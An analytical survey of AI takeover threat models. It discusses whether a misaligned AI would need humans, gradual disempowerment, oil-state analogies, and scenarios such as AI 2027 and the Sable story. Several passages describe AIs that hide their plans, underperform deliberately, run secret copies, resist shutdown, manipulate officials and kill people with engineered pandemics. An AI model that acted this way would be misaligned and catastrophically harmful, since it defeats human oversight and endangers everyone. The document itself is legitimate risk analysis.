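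Greenblatt turns these considerations into rough numbers. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI which took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, because the AI was impatient or in a race with others, or simply never got around to it. (Human organisations are also bad at carrying out very cheap, very minor wishes.) Small motives would then exist and be enough in

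0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70% of takeovers. After adjusting for stronger motives and slower growth, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. Violence during the takeover and AI systems that wanted to harm people bring the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die on average, so overall a takeover would kill about half of humanity in expectation.

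This result depends mostly on the 85% figure. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. If the figure were 15% instead of 85%, small motives would save people in only 12% of takeovers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and his views have changed before. In comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to 20%.

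### Could people pay their way?

If an AI cared nothing for people, they might still try to trade with it for their survival. The usual reason to think this could work is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. According to this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best case for applying comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. He imagines that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. It makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. As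 long as computing power is limited, there will be work left for people that AI could do better, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

A simple example shows both what the principle guarantees and what it doesn't. Suppose that robots and people can make circuit boards or pack crates:

| | Boards made in a day | Crates packed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 100 | 100 |
| One person | 1 | 10 |

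In the time a robot takes to pack a crate, it could have made one board, while a person could have made only a tenth of a board in the time they take. The person and the robot's owner therefore both gain if the owner pays between a tenth of a board and one board per crate. At half a board per crate, a person who packs ten crates a day earns five boards instead of the one they could have made alone. The owner pays those five boards but gets ten from the robot in the time it would have spent packing.

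Now suppose the land needed to feed one person could earn 20 boards a day if the AI covered it with solar panels. A person can't earn more than 10 boards a day by packing crates, because above that price the AI would use its own robots. Someone who has to rent the land therefore can't afford to eat, even though every trade still leaves both sides better off.

A person who owned the land could live on it, or on the rent, as long as the AI respected property. But the AI gains at most nine boards a day by trading with that person, and 20 by taking the land. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

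The standard warning is about horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Their numbers still fell steeply after the car arrived, because their owners had better uses for the stables and the time. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* says that if AI can do human work with fewer physical resources, people will have a comparative advantage "only in theory". In practice, using the resources that keep people alive to run more AI would be more profitable.

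Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, agrees that comparative advantage can hold even when wages are too low to buy enough food. But he does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Smith also accepts the point about horses. He thinks governments might have to restrict how much land and energy data centres can use, and expects most would do so before letting people starve.

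These replies are reasonable for a society that people still govern, but if a misaligned AI governed, it would decide whether to pay the dividends and where to put the data centres. People with nothing valuable to sell would depend on its goodwill.

### Would machines drift towards a lethal world?

So far, the outcome has depended mainly on what the AI wants. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that in the long run this would make no difference. In their view, any machine industry that could sustain itself would eventually kill everyone, even if its makers had given it good intentions. Ellen sets out the argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed*:

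1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient AI has to keep producing new ones, along with the conditions for producing them.
2. New parts and programs differ from old ones. Some happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help to produce more parts like themselves, and these become more common, whatever the AI intends.
3. No control system can detect and correct all such effects, and those that escape detection are free to spread.
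4. Machines need different conditions from people.
5. The environment therefore changes to suit machines until people can no longer live in it.

Landry and Ellen call this process substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material something is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, states that building a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, the process would end all carbon-based life on Earth.

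Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Evolution usually works far more slowly, but Ellen argues that machines could reuse existing software and reproduce their hardware in days or months. Intelligence might not protect an AI from the process. Rats are far more capable than *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, but can't stop it from removing their fear of cats, which then eat the rats and catch the parasite. Ellen admits that the analogy is incomplete, because machine variants that spread this way might help the AI's other parts instead of harming them.

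One critic replies that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection. An AI could keep many copies of itself that constantly compared their software and shut down any copy that had changed. It could also put most of its industry on other planets and only guard the Earth from a distance. Since Landry and Ellen claim that safety is impossible, one workable method would refute them.

Ellen answers that methods for catching errors in computer files don't extend to the unpredictable ways thousands of factories and learning programs affect one another and the world around them. Saying that an "aligned" AI would solve the problem assumes that an AI could stay aligned, which Ellen denies.

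Ellen has a point about files. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal almost any accidental change to a robot's blueprint, but it can't reveal that the robot's factory is slowly poisoning a river. However, an AI that wanted to protect people could monitor their health and surroundings and investigate when something went wrong, so it would not have to predict every harmful effect. For example, industry had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before scientists discovered that they were damaging the ozone layer, and governments then phased them out.

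The argument that machines would make the planet lethal because their needs differ from ours is also weak. Ellen notes that hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures than people can, but this doesn't mean that it works better in conditions that would kill us. Making hardware requires extreme conditions, but these can be confined. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and chip companies melt it inside furnaces while the people outside are comfortable. Some pressure towards a less habitable Earth is plausible, since machines have no use for oxygen and moisture corrodes them, but it does not follow that no AI could ever resist it.

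The argument is more worrying if many independent AI systems share the planet. Another critic pointed to cattle in India, which most Hindus don't eat, as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself. Ellen replied that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because any group that ignored it could keep growing at people's expense. One AI, or a firm alliance of them, might enforce that restraint. If there were thousands of rivals, people would need the AIs that wanted to protect them to be stronger than the rest.

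## Can people be replaced without any seizure of power?

People might willingly give AI systems their jobs, their companies and eventually their governments, because each step saves money or brings better results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a long series of such steps could leave humanity permanently without influence, even if no AI sought power and AI abilities improved only gradually.

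### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence simply because their work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

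Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of it. If AI did the work instead, most wages would disappear, and companies would sell more to whoever still had money, including other automated companies. Nobody would have to plan this. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make skilled workers scarcer and AI even more attractive.

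Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas, which until now have needed living people to spread them. This has limited how harmful a lasting idea can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, once had several thousand members and now have two or three. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what appeared online, an ideology could keep spreading while its human believers died out.

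Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney" as an early example. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence that culture could escape human control, because Sydney did little harm and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

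States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the parliament building. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would have less to fear from such refusals and less reason to pay for schools.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to correct failing ones only shifts the burden to the healthy ones. For example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for food, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. AI companies could also use their growing profits to lobby politicians and buy media outlets, making it harder for voters to protect the payments.

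These links between institutions can spread repairs as well as damage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition and conflict that new technologies have often provoked. Some opposition of this kind already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some authorities ban AI legal advice. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that places that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. Resistance would therefore have to be widespread to last, which is much harder to achieve than a local ban.

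### How prosperity could end in hunger

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may become much richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in its direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute because people and machines need some of the same scarce things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy has grown a thousandfold and people receive 1% of its income. Together they earn ten times what the whole world earns today, and machines can make them all the clothes and phones they want. But there is no more land than before. If AI-run companies spend a tenth of their income on land, people who spent everything they had on it could afford only

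0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

of the total. If they needed 10% to feed themselves, some would go hungry. Nobody would have attacked them or even refused to trade with them. A government could prevent this by reserving farmland for people, but it would have to keep doing so as the land became more and more valuable for other uses.

Companies might also stop making things that people need. An insulin factory, for example, relies on specialised suppliers. If those suppliers could earn far more by serving AI companies, insulin might become expensive and then impossible to find. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to be gradual and uneven, with entertainment staying cheap while some necessities run out.

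They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes, and thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. Industries would first have to be able to sustain themselves without people, so Critch's dates are far too early if Lee is even roughly right about robots. People would also have to be slow to notice the process and unable to stop it after it had begun to kill them. Hunger is hard to overlook, and hungry people have often brought down governments.

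### Handing over the keys

Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if every AI does what its owner asks. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views rather than those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about superintelligent systems whose goals are incompatible with human survival. The author argues that these systems will not need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand over the keys "willingly and enthusiastically". The essay lists five objections and answers them:

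| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| People won't let AI into crucial systems. | They already do, because it pays, and they will give the most work to the most capable AI. |
| People will keep control and won't let AI act in ways they don't understand. | Those who check every decision will lose to competitors who don't. |
| People will remove an AI that behaves strangely. | Nobody has built an off switch for advanced AI, and society will depend on it. |
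| If necessary, people will shut down power grids or parts of the economy. | Political factions and rival countries won't agree to anything so costly. |
| People will act before it is too late. | Experts will disagree about the danger, and each new system will be harder to give up. |

The reply to the first objection is convincing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

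The essay uses two imaginary investment firms with equally good trading systems to show why people would stop checking an AI's decisions. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. But firms can also lose money by delegating carelessly. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. Such losses give companies a reason to keep people watching until AI becomes reliable, but they would give much less protection against an AI that performed well for years because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

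One example given of failed coordination is from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and people instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for one minute. But this tribute is a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, governments told about half the world's population to stay at home because of Covid-19, at enormous cost. However, the virus was already killing people, and countries still disagreed about what to do.

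An AI that was saving lives would be harder to switch off. In the essay's example, a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100. Removing the AI would restore what everyone recently considered normal, but it would look like letting 100 more people die every week. A government would need very strong evidence of danger to order the removal, and a misaligned AI might not give it any.

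### Could every state become an oil state?

Binder argues that governments, like other institutions, serve people because they need them. Rulers have had to listen to their citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, whereas rulers with oil revenue can ignore their people and often do. Binder concludes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", though he adds that this is not inevitable.

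The comparison is useful because researchers have studied oil states for over fifty years. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He argued that a government living on payments from abroad gains independence from its citizens because it doesn't have to tax them. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

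A good deal of evidence suggests that oil helps dictatorships survive. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no dictatorship with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. In a field experiment in Indonesia, people watched officials more closely when prompted to think about taxation, but not when the money was a windfall. The link between oil and dictatorship appears only from the late 1970s, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and begun to collect the profits themselves. This timing supports Binder's argument because it suggests that what matters is where the government gets its money.

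When a country's oil production declines, its government tends to become more democratic. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many places at the time, but even relative to the general trend among oil producers, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points after 15 years. They were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

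Some researchers doubt that oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that the result reverses if the analysis lets the effect differ after 1980. Smith and Waldner think that the problem is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that oil may have helped democracy elsewhere. Oil money arguably supported Venezuelan democracy for decades, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while major producers. But Ross counts Mexico's oil wealth as modest, so the two sides disagree partly about which countries are oil states.

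Established democracies fit Binder's claim least well. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is. The United States and Canada also stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise. Ross finds the evidence on existing democracies mixed, partly because few of them have much oil. A dictator who doesn't need taxes is probably harder to remove, but we can't conclude that a democracy will fail once it no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

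A government can also ignore people's opinions without neglecting their needs. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims in its comparison with oil states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong, since both are rich countries that give their citizens extensive public services. Ross describes such spending as a common way for oil governments to buy off opponents.

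But oil states need to buy off opponents because those opponents can still cause trouble. In late 1978, strikes by oil workers in Iran, the country Mahdavy had written about, cut off much of the government's income and helped bring down the Shah. A fully automated state would have machines in the oil fields, the police and the army, and much less reason to buy anyone's loyalty. No oil state has been in that position. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the danger to established democracies in the early stages of automation, and understate the danger to everyone once the state no longer needs people.

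### Would owners and voters keep control?

In a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin objects that machines don't own themselves. If people own all the AI systems, they receive the income the systems produce, so they need not become poorer.

But ownership protects only those who own something. If a few thousand people held nearly all the shares, most of humanity would lose its influence to other humans rather than to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, guesses that gradual disempowerment of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe is ten times less likely than this kind of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

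Owners can also lose their power while keeping their titles. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues mention a similar example, the English landowners who lost influence to industrialists despite starting out far richer. But Parliament fought a civil war and executed Charles I in the course of taking power from the monarchy, so this history is also evidence for Jedlička's view that large shifts of power provoke conflict.

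Human votes could also lose their influence. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber humans in the electorate. People could avoid this by not giving robots the vote, but it would be harder to stop politicians from relying on AI advisers whose work only other AI systems could check.

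Relying on AI might be good if the AI acted for the people it served. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could give people more effective control over their situation. Someone with an AI adviser as capable as any company's would be hard to cheat or outmanoeuvre.

One of Kulveit's co-authors, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answers that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. The comment describes local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats that rule out any agreement. The co-author is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Intelligence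 alone doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, but AI could make cheating easier to detect, for instance by inspecting weapons factories that neither side would let the other's officials enter.

A handover that took 40 years instead of ten would give people more chances to stop it, though they would still have to act. Kapoor and colleagues expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations can, however quickly AI improves. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability but think these need serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. The rapid adoption that Pendleton and colleagues describe suggests that the lag may be shorter in some of those fields. Slow institutions would also be slow to write rules for AI.

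### Is a gradual handover a takeover?

If people put AI systems with undesirable goals in charge, as in the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the result is a misaligned takeover. It would not meet Bales's narrower definition, which requires AI systems to seize power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, each AI may do exactly what its company or ministry wants. A trading system maximises profit because its owners told it to, and the harm comes from the combined effect of many such systems. People could lose their influence forever without any AI having goals that its makers did not intend. Calling this permanent disempowerment a misaligned takeover would be misleading and would suggest the wrong remedy, since making AI systems more obedient to their owners might do nothing to prevent it.

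Handing decisions to AI is neither a takeover nor permanent disempowerment if people can still take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI does not by itself disempower anyone. The danger comes when people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions, revise objectives and change how they use AI. A city that lets software run its water supply keeps control as long as it can replace the software, but it may have lost control if the engineers who understood the pipes have retired and the council can't manage without the supplier.

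Heninger argues that an AI's need for humans protects people, because an AI that killed its workforce would destroy itself. In a gradual handover, people remove that protection themselves by paying for the robots, teaching AI systems to do their jobs and changing the laws that stand in the way. Their cooperation is essential at the start, because only they have anything to hand over, but unnecessary by the end. By then, the electricity workers who could once have stopped the AI by going on strike would have retired on good pensions, and nobody would have hired people to replace them.

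## How do the best-known takeover scenarios deal with the need for humans?

Arguments about AI takeover can be vague about who keeps the electricity on, but a story has to give some answer. The older stories mostly gave a quick one, in which the AI invents a technology that can build anything and stops needing people almost at once. In two of the best-known recent stories, *AI 2027* and the tale of an AI called Sable, people stay useful for years and help to build what replaces them. (Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, from 2025, is another widely read example of the genre.)

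### One human helper

Yudkowsky published the most famous older takeover scenario in 2008. As *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* retells it, an AI with only an internet connection learns to design proteins for particular jobs and orders them from commercial laboratories. It pays, blackmails or tricks one person to get them to combine the deliveries. The result is a crude molecular machine that follows instructions and builds better machines, until the AI has full nanotechnology.

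This AI needs very little from people. The laboratory staff and couriers do their ordinary jobs, and the one helper needn't know what the deliveries are for. After that, microscopic machines can make whatever the AI wants, including more of themselves. Turchin points out in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that if the AI could also move its computations onto the new machines, it would no longer depend on a few data centres that people could bomb or unplug.

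The scenario depends almost entirely on the step from custom-made proteins to a machine that can build other machines. One reader of the post mocked this step with a story set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone better than any human clerk. The story makes fun of scenarios that give the AI a future technology and assume that nobody else will have it.

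In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins accurately, and other AI systems now design new proteins. Laboratories all over the world use both, but this has not led to self-building machines. A superintelligence might find a route from proteins to nanotechnology that human chemists have missed, but predicting and designing proteins has turned out to be far from enough to build such machines.

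Other readers suggested slower plots, such as an AI running a very successful company and using the profits to buy robot manufacturers. Someone replied that even an AI chief executive would have to act within the role, so it could negotiate a merger but couldn't tell its scientists to make weapons. Another reader expected a hidden AI to work for decades to prevent wars and power cuts, since these might destroy the computers it ran on. While it still needed people, such an AI would be hard to distinguish from one that was friendly to humanity.

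### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* retells the nanotechnology story but places it within a more general plot, which has four phases:

1. Pre-criticality: human programmers do most of the work of improving an AI.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes better at this work than its programmers, and soon surpasses people in strategy, persuasion, hacking and research.
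3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan and hides it while gathering computing power and money. It may persuade people to act as its hands.
4. Overt implementation: the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may attack anyone who could resist, or simply start building.

The AI stops needing people somewhere between the third and fourth phases. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop far better technology than ours, so he does not describe an industrial build-up that would make this possible. In the last phase, people might die even if the AI didn't consider them worth attacking, because its construction projects could cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computers, perhaps within days or weeks. That speed would require self-replicating machines of some kind, since an industry that doubled every year would grow by less than 2% in a week.

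The scenario depends on the second phase, because an AI only slightly ahead of its rivals could hardly prepare in secret and then defy everyone. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 response to Bostrom's book, Robin Hanson argued that one project was very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, since progress usually comes from many innovations by many groups. So far, several leading AI companies have stayed close together, as Hanson would expect. But none of their systems has gone through anything like Bostrom's second phase, so the main disagreement remains open.

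Turchin's scenario of a robot industry in one captured country does not need nanotechnology. The AI stops at one country because a method that works on a dictatorship may fail on a democracy, and capturing many governments at once would be hard. But stopping there gives other AI systems time to capture other countries. Putting the robot industry underground would help hide it but rule out solar power. *AI 2027* avoids most of these difficulties by having the governments of the United States and China build the robots on purpose.

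### *AI 2027*: people build the robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking roughly 50 times as fast. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

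Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. What the AI needs from people then changes almost every year:

| Period | What the AI needs from people |
|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Permission to keep running, and more authority |
| 2028 | Money, legal exemptions, and labour to build factories and robots |
| 2029 | Supplies from the human economy, though less and less, and consent to expand |
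| 2030 | Only the land they live on |

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 prefers to wait because humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and starting to colonise space a few years late would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach. In Carlsmith's framework, the AI would lose little by waiting and a great deal if the coup failed.

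Agent-5 makes itself useful to officials by giving them excellent advice, trading favours, and telling them what they already want to hear about beating China. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately do not give it the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This choice is sensible because the effects of AI persuasion fade quickly in experiments, and an adviser whom officials consult for hours every day doesn't need to change their minds permanently in one conversation.

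In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces the American military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in the earpiece society that Cotra and Lee discuss. Lee doubted that people would put up with such an arrangement, but *AI 2027* suggests that unemployment and high pay might persuade them.

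By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from the rest of the world. Trade makes it grow faster, especially at the start, when it relies on deliveries from the human economy and can strip existing equipment for parts.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces both. It serves the two misaligned AI systems, though people believe it will serve both countries. By the end of the year most people live on a generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. A few still sell things to the robot economy, such as old machinery for scrap. Poverty has ended, most diseases have cures, and trust in AI grows with every week that nothing goes wrong.

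In 2030 Consensus-1 runs out of room. It builds around people for about three months, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It stores scans of human brains and later breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. This resembles Soares's worry that an AI with some fondness for humanity might replace us with a version it liked better.

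Consensus-1 therefore passes Heninger's test. By the time it kills everyone, its machines have been running power stations openly, with people's encouragement, so it does not have to risk learning how afterwards. It also has the means to hunt survivors after society collapses, which RAND's researchers thought an AI would need. If an AI were going to kill everyone, this would be a much more rational way to do it than a surprise attack from a rented data centre.

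### Is eighteen months long enough?

The least certain step is the one from mid-2028, when human workers are building the factories, to late 2029, when the factories need almost no people. Kokotajlo and colleagues give enough numbers to check parts of this step.

If the zones make a million robots a month at the start of 2029, and output doubles every six to twelve months, they would make another 30 to 60 million by the middle of 2030. Running around the clock, these robots would work as many hours as roughly 130 to 250 million full-time human workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, so the robots might be able to replace them if they were as skilled. There would still be fewer than the 100 million robots Lee has in mind.

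Reaching a million robots a month by the end of 2028 looks harder. By one of the lower counts, the world shipped under 4,000 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026. Getting from there to a million takes about eight doublings, which at the recent pace of one every six months would take until the spring of 2030. This comparison is a little too strict, because the story's figure probably isn't limited to humanoids. In the other ending, where the committee shuts Agent-4 down, the robots include vehicles and assembly-line equipment.

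In that ending, the robots come from converted car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the conversion would be faster than any in history, and justify the speed by having superintelligences direct every worker and track every delivery. They compare it to the Second World War, but Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. Much of that delay came from planning mistakes and untrained workers, which an AI might well avoid, but some came from waiting for tools and materials.

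The hardest part of the scenario to believe is how much the robot economy has built by 2030, when it has filled "large parts of the ocean". Even a tenth of the ocean is more than three times the area of the United States, and an economy that doubled once or twice a year could not cover it so soon after making its first million robots. In Binder's model of an automated economy, energy output takes about four years to double from today's level. However, the order of events doesn't depend on their speed. Consensus-1 could just as easily wait until 2040, as long as nobody took its power away before then.

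### Objections to *AI 2027*

One criticism is that human skills would take much longer to replace than these scenarios assume. In *Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that any superintelligence would need willing human experts for at least a decade to keep chip factories productive. Much of these experts' knowledge is an intuitive sense that something is wrong with a production run, and an AI that seized power by force would lose their cooperation.

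This is a good argument against a coup in 2027, but Agent-5 doesn't attempt one. The argument is weaker against what Agent-5 does instead, because well-paid experts keep working beside it while it learns. dnhkng accepts that the abilities that lead to superintelligence would also automate human jobs, so the remaining dispute is whether the learning takes two years or ten. In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple puts an irreversible loss of control 1–5 years away but extinction 10–20 years away. *AI 2027* puts only two and a half years between the two events.

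Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised what may be a more serious objection in a 2025 response to the story. He argued that the AI's powers grow enormously in it while human defences barely improve. A civilisation that had cured most diseases by 2029 ought to be very good at detecting and stopping new ones, and much harder to kill than ours. But in the race ending, one AI runs nearly everything by then, presumably including the laboratories and hospitals. Buterin's objection holds only if people keep some defences that this AI doesn't control. The crucial decision therefore comes earlier, in 2027 and 2028, when governments could still have relied on several independent systems.

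A third group of critics doubts the order of events. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow AI research, and regulations and the time needed to build factories to slow the automation of everything else. In *AI 2027*, computing shortages hardly slow research, so superintelligence arrives while people still do nearly all the physical work. If the sceptics are right about research but wrong about factories, robots would spread for years before AI became superhuman. A takeover would then come later, but the AI might need people much less by then.

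### What changed in 2026

Events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, used a working estimate of roughly 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, the million robots a month would arrive around the end of 2030 instead of 2028, and the killing would happen in early 2033. A million a month is 12 million a year, not far above the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière estimate the world could plausibly make by the end of 2030. But the 65% comes from checking the story's predictions for 2025, which were mostly about software and money, so it may not apply to factories.

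According to a summary of his interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo still expects the default path to lead to takeover and human extinction, because a superintelligence could pursue its goals better without us.

In January 2026 the group published a variation by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when the company tries to shut it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

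Both of Veld's main changes make the AI's dependence on humans a bigger problem. In the original story, the AI can wait for its robots because people trust it and it has made a deal with its only serious rival. An AI that faces shutdown and has two close competitors might have to act while people still run all the power stations. It would then need human allies, or a way to survive without controlling the world.

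The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the scenario's authors give something like this a 5–20% chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

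The delay would not preserve AI's need for human workers. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, which it could hardly do without enormous numbers of robots. If a misaligned superintelligence did appear in 2040, industry might already be largely automated. The plan's safety therefore comes from having more time to make AI trustworthy and from each country's ability to inspect the other, rather than from the protection that Heninger describes.

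### Sable: a workforce that shrinks as robots replace it

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a story in which an AI kills people long before it can do without them. A company called Galvanic trains the AI, named Sable, and has it work on math problems overnight. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but it holds back to avoid attention.

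According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic's customers then install Sable on their networks, and a secret copy starts running on 2,000 GPUs outside the company's control. At this stage Sable uses many kinds of human help. It earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, bribes researchers and gives criminals useful software. A human intermediary sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn.

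Within about half a year, Sable's main concern is that somebody will build a rival AI. It can sabotage most of the companies that might do so, but it can't reach some military laboratories. It wants to weaken human control without damaging the infrastructure it depends on. A plague that simply killed people would destroy its workforce, so it causes a pandemic that lets it choose whom to save. Victims develop cancer and need individual treatments, which only Sable's smaller public version can design quickly enough. In response, humanity devotes all the world's GPUs to running that version.

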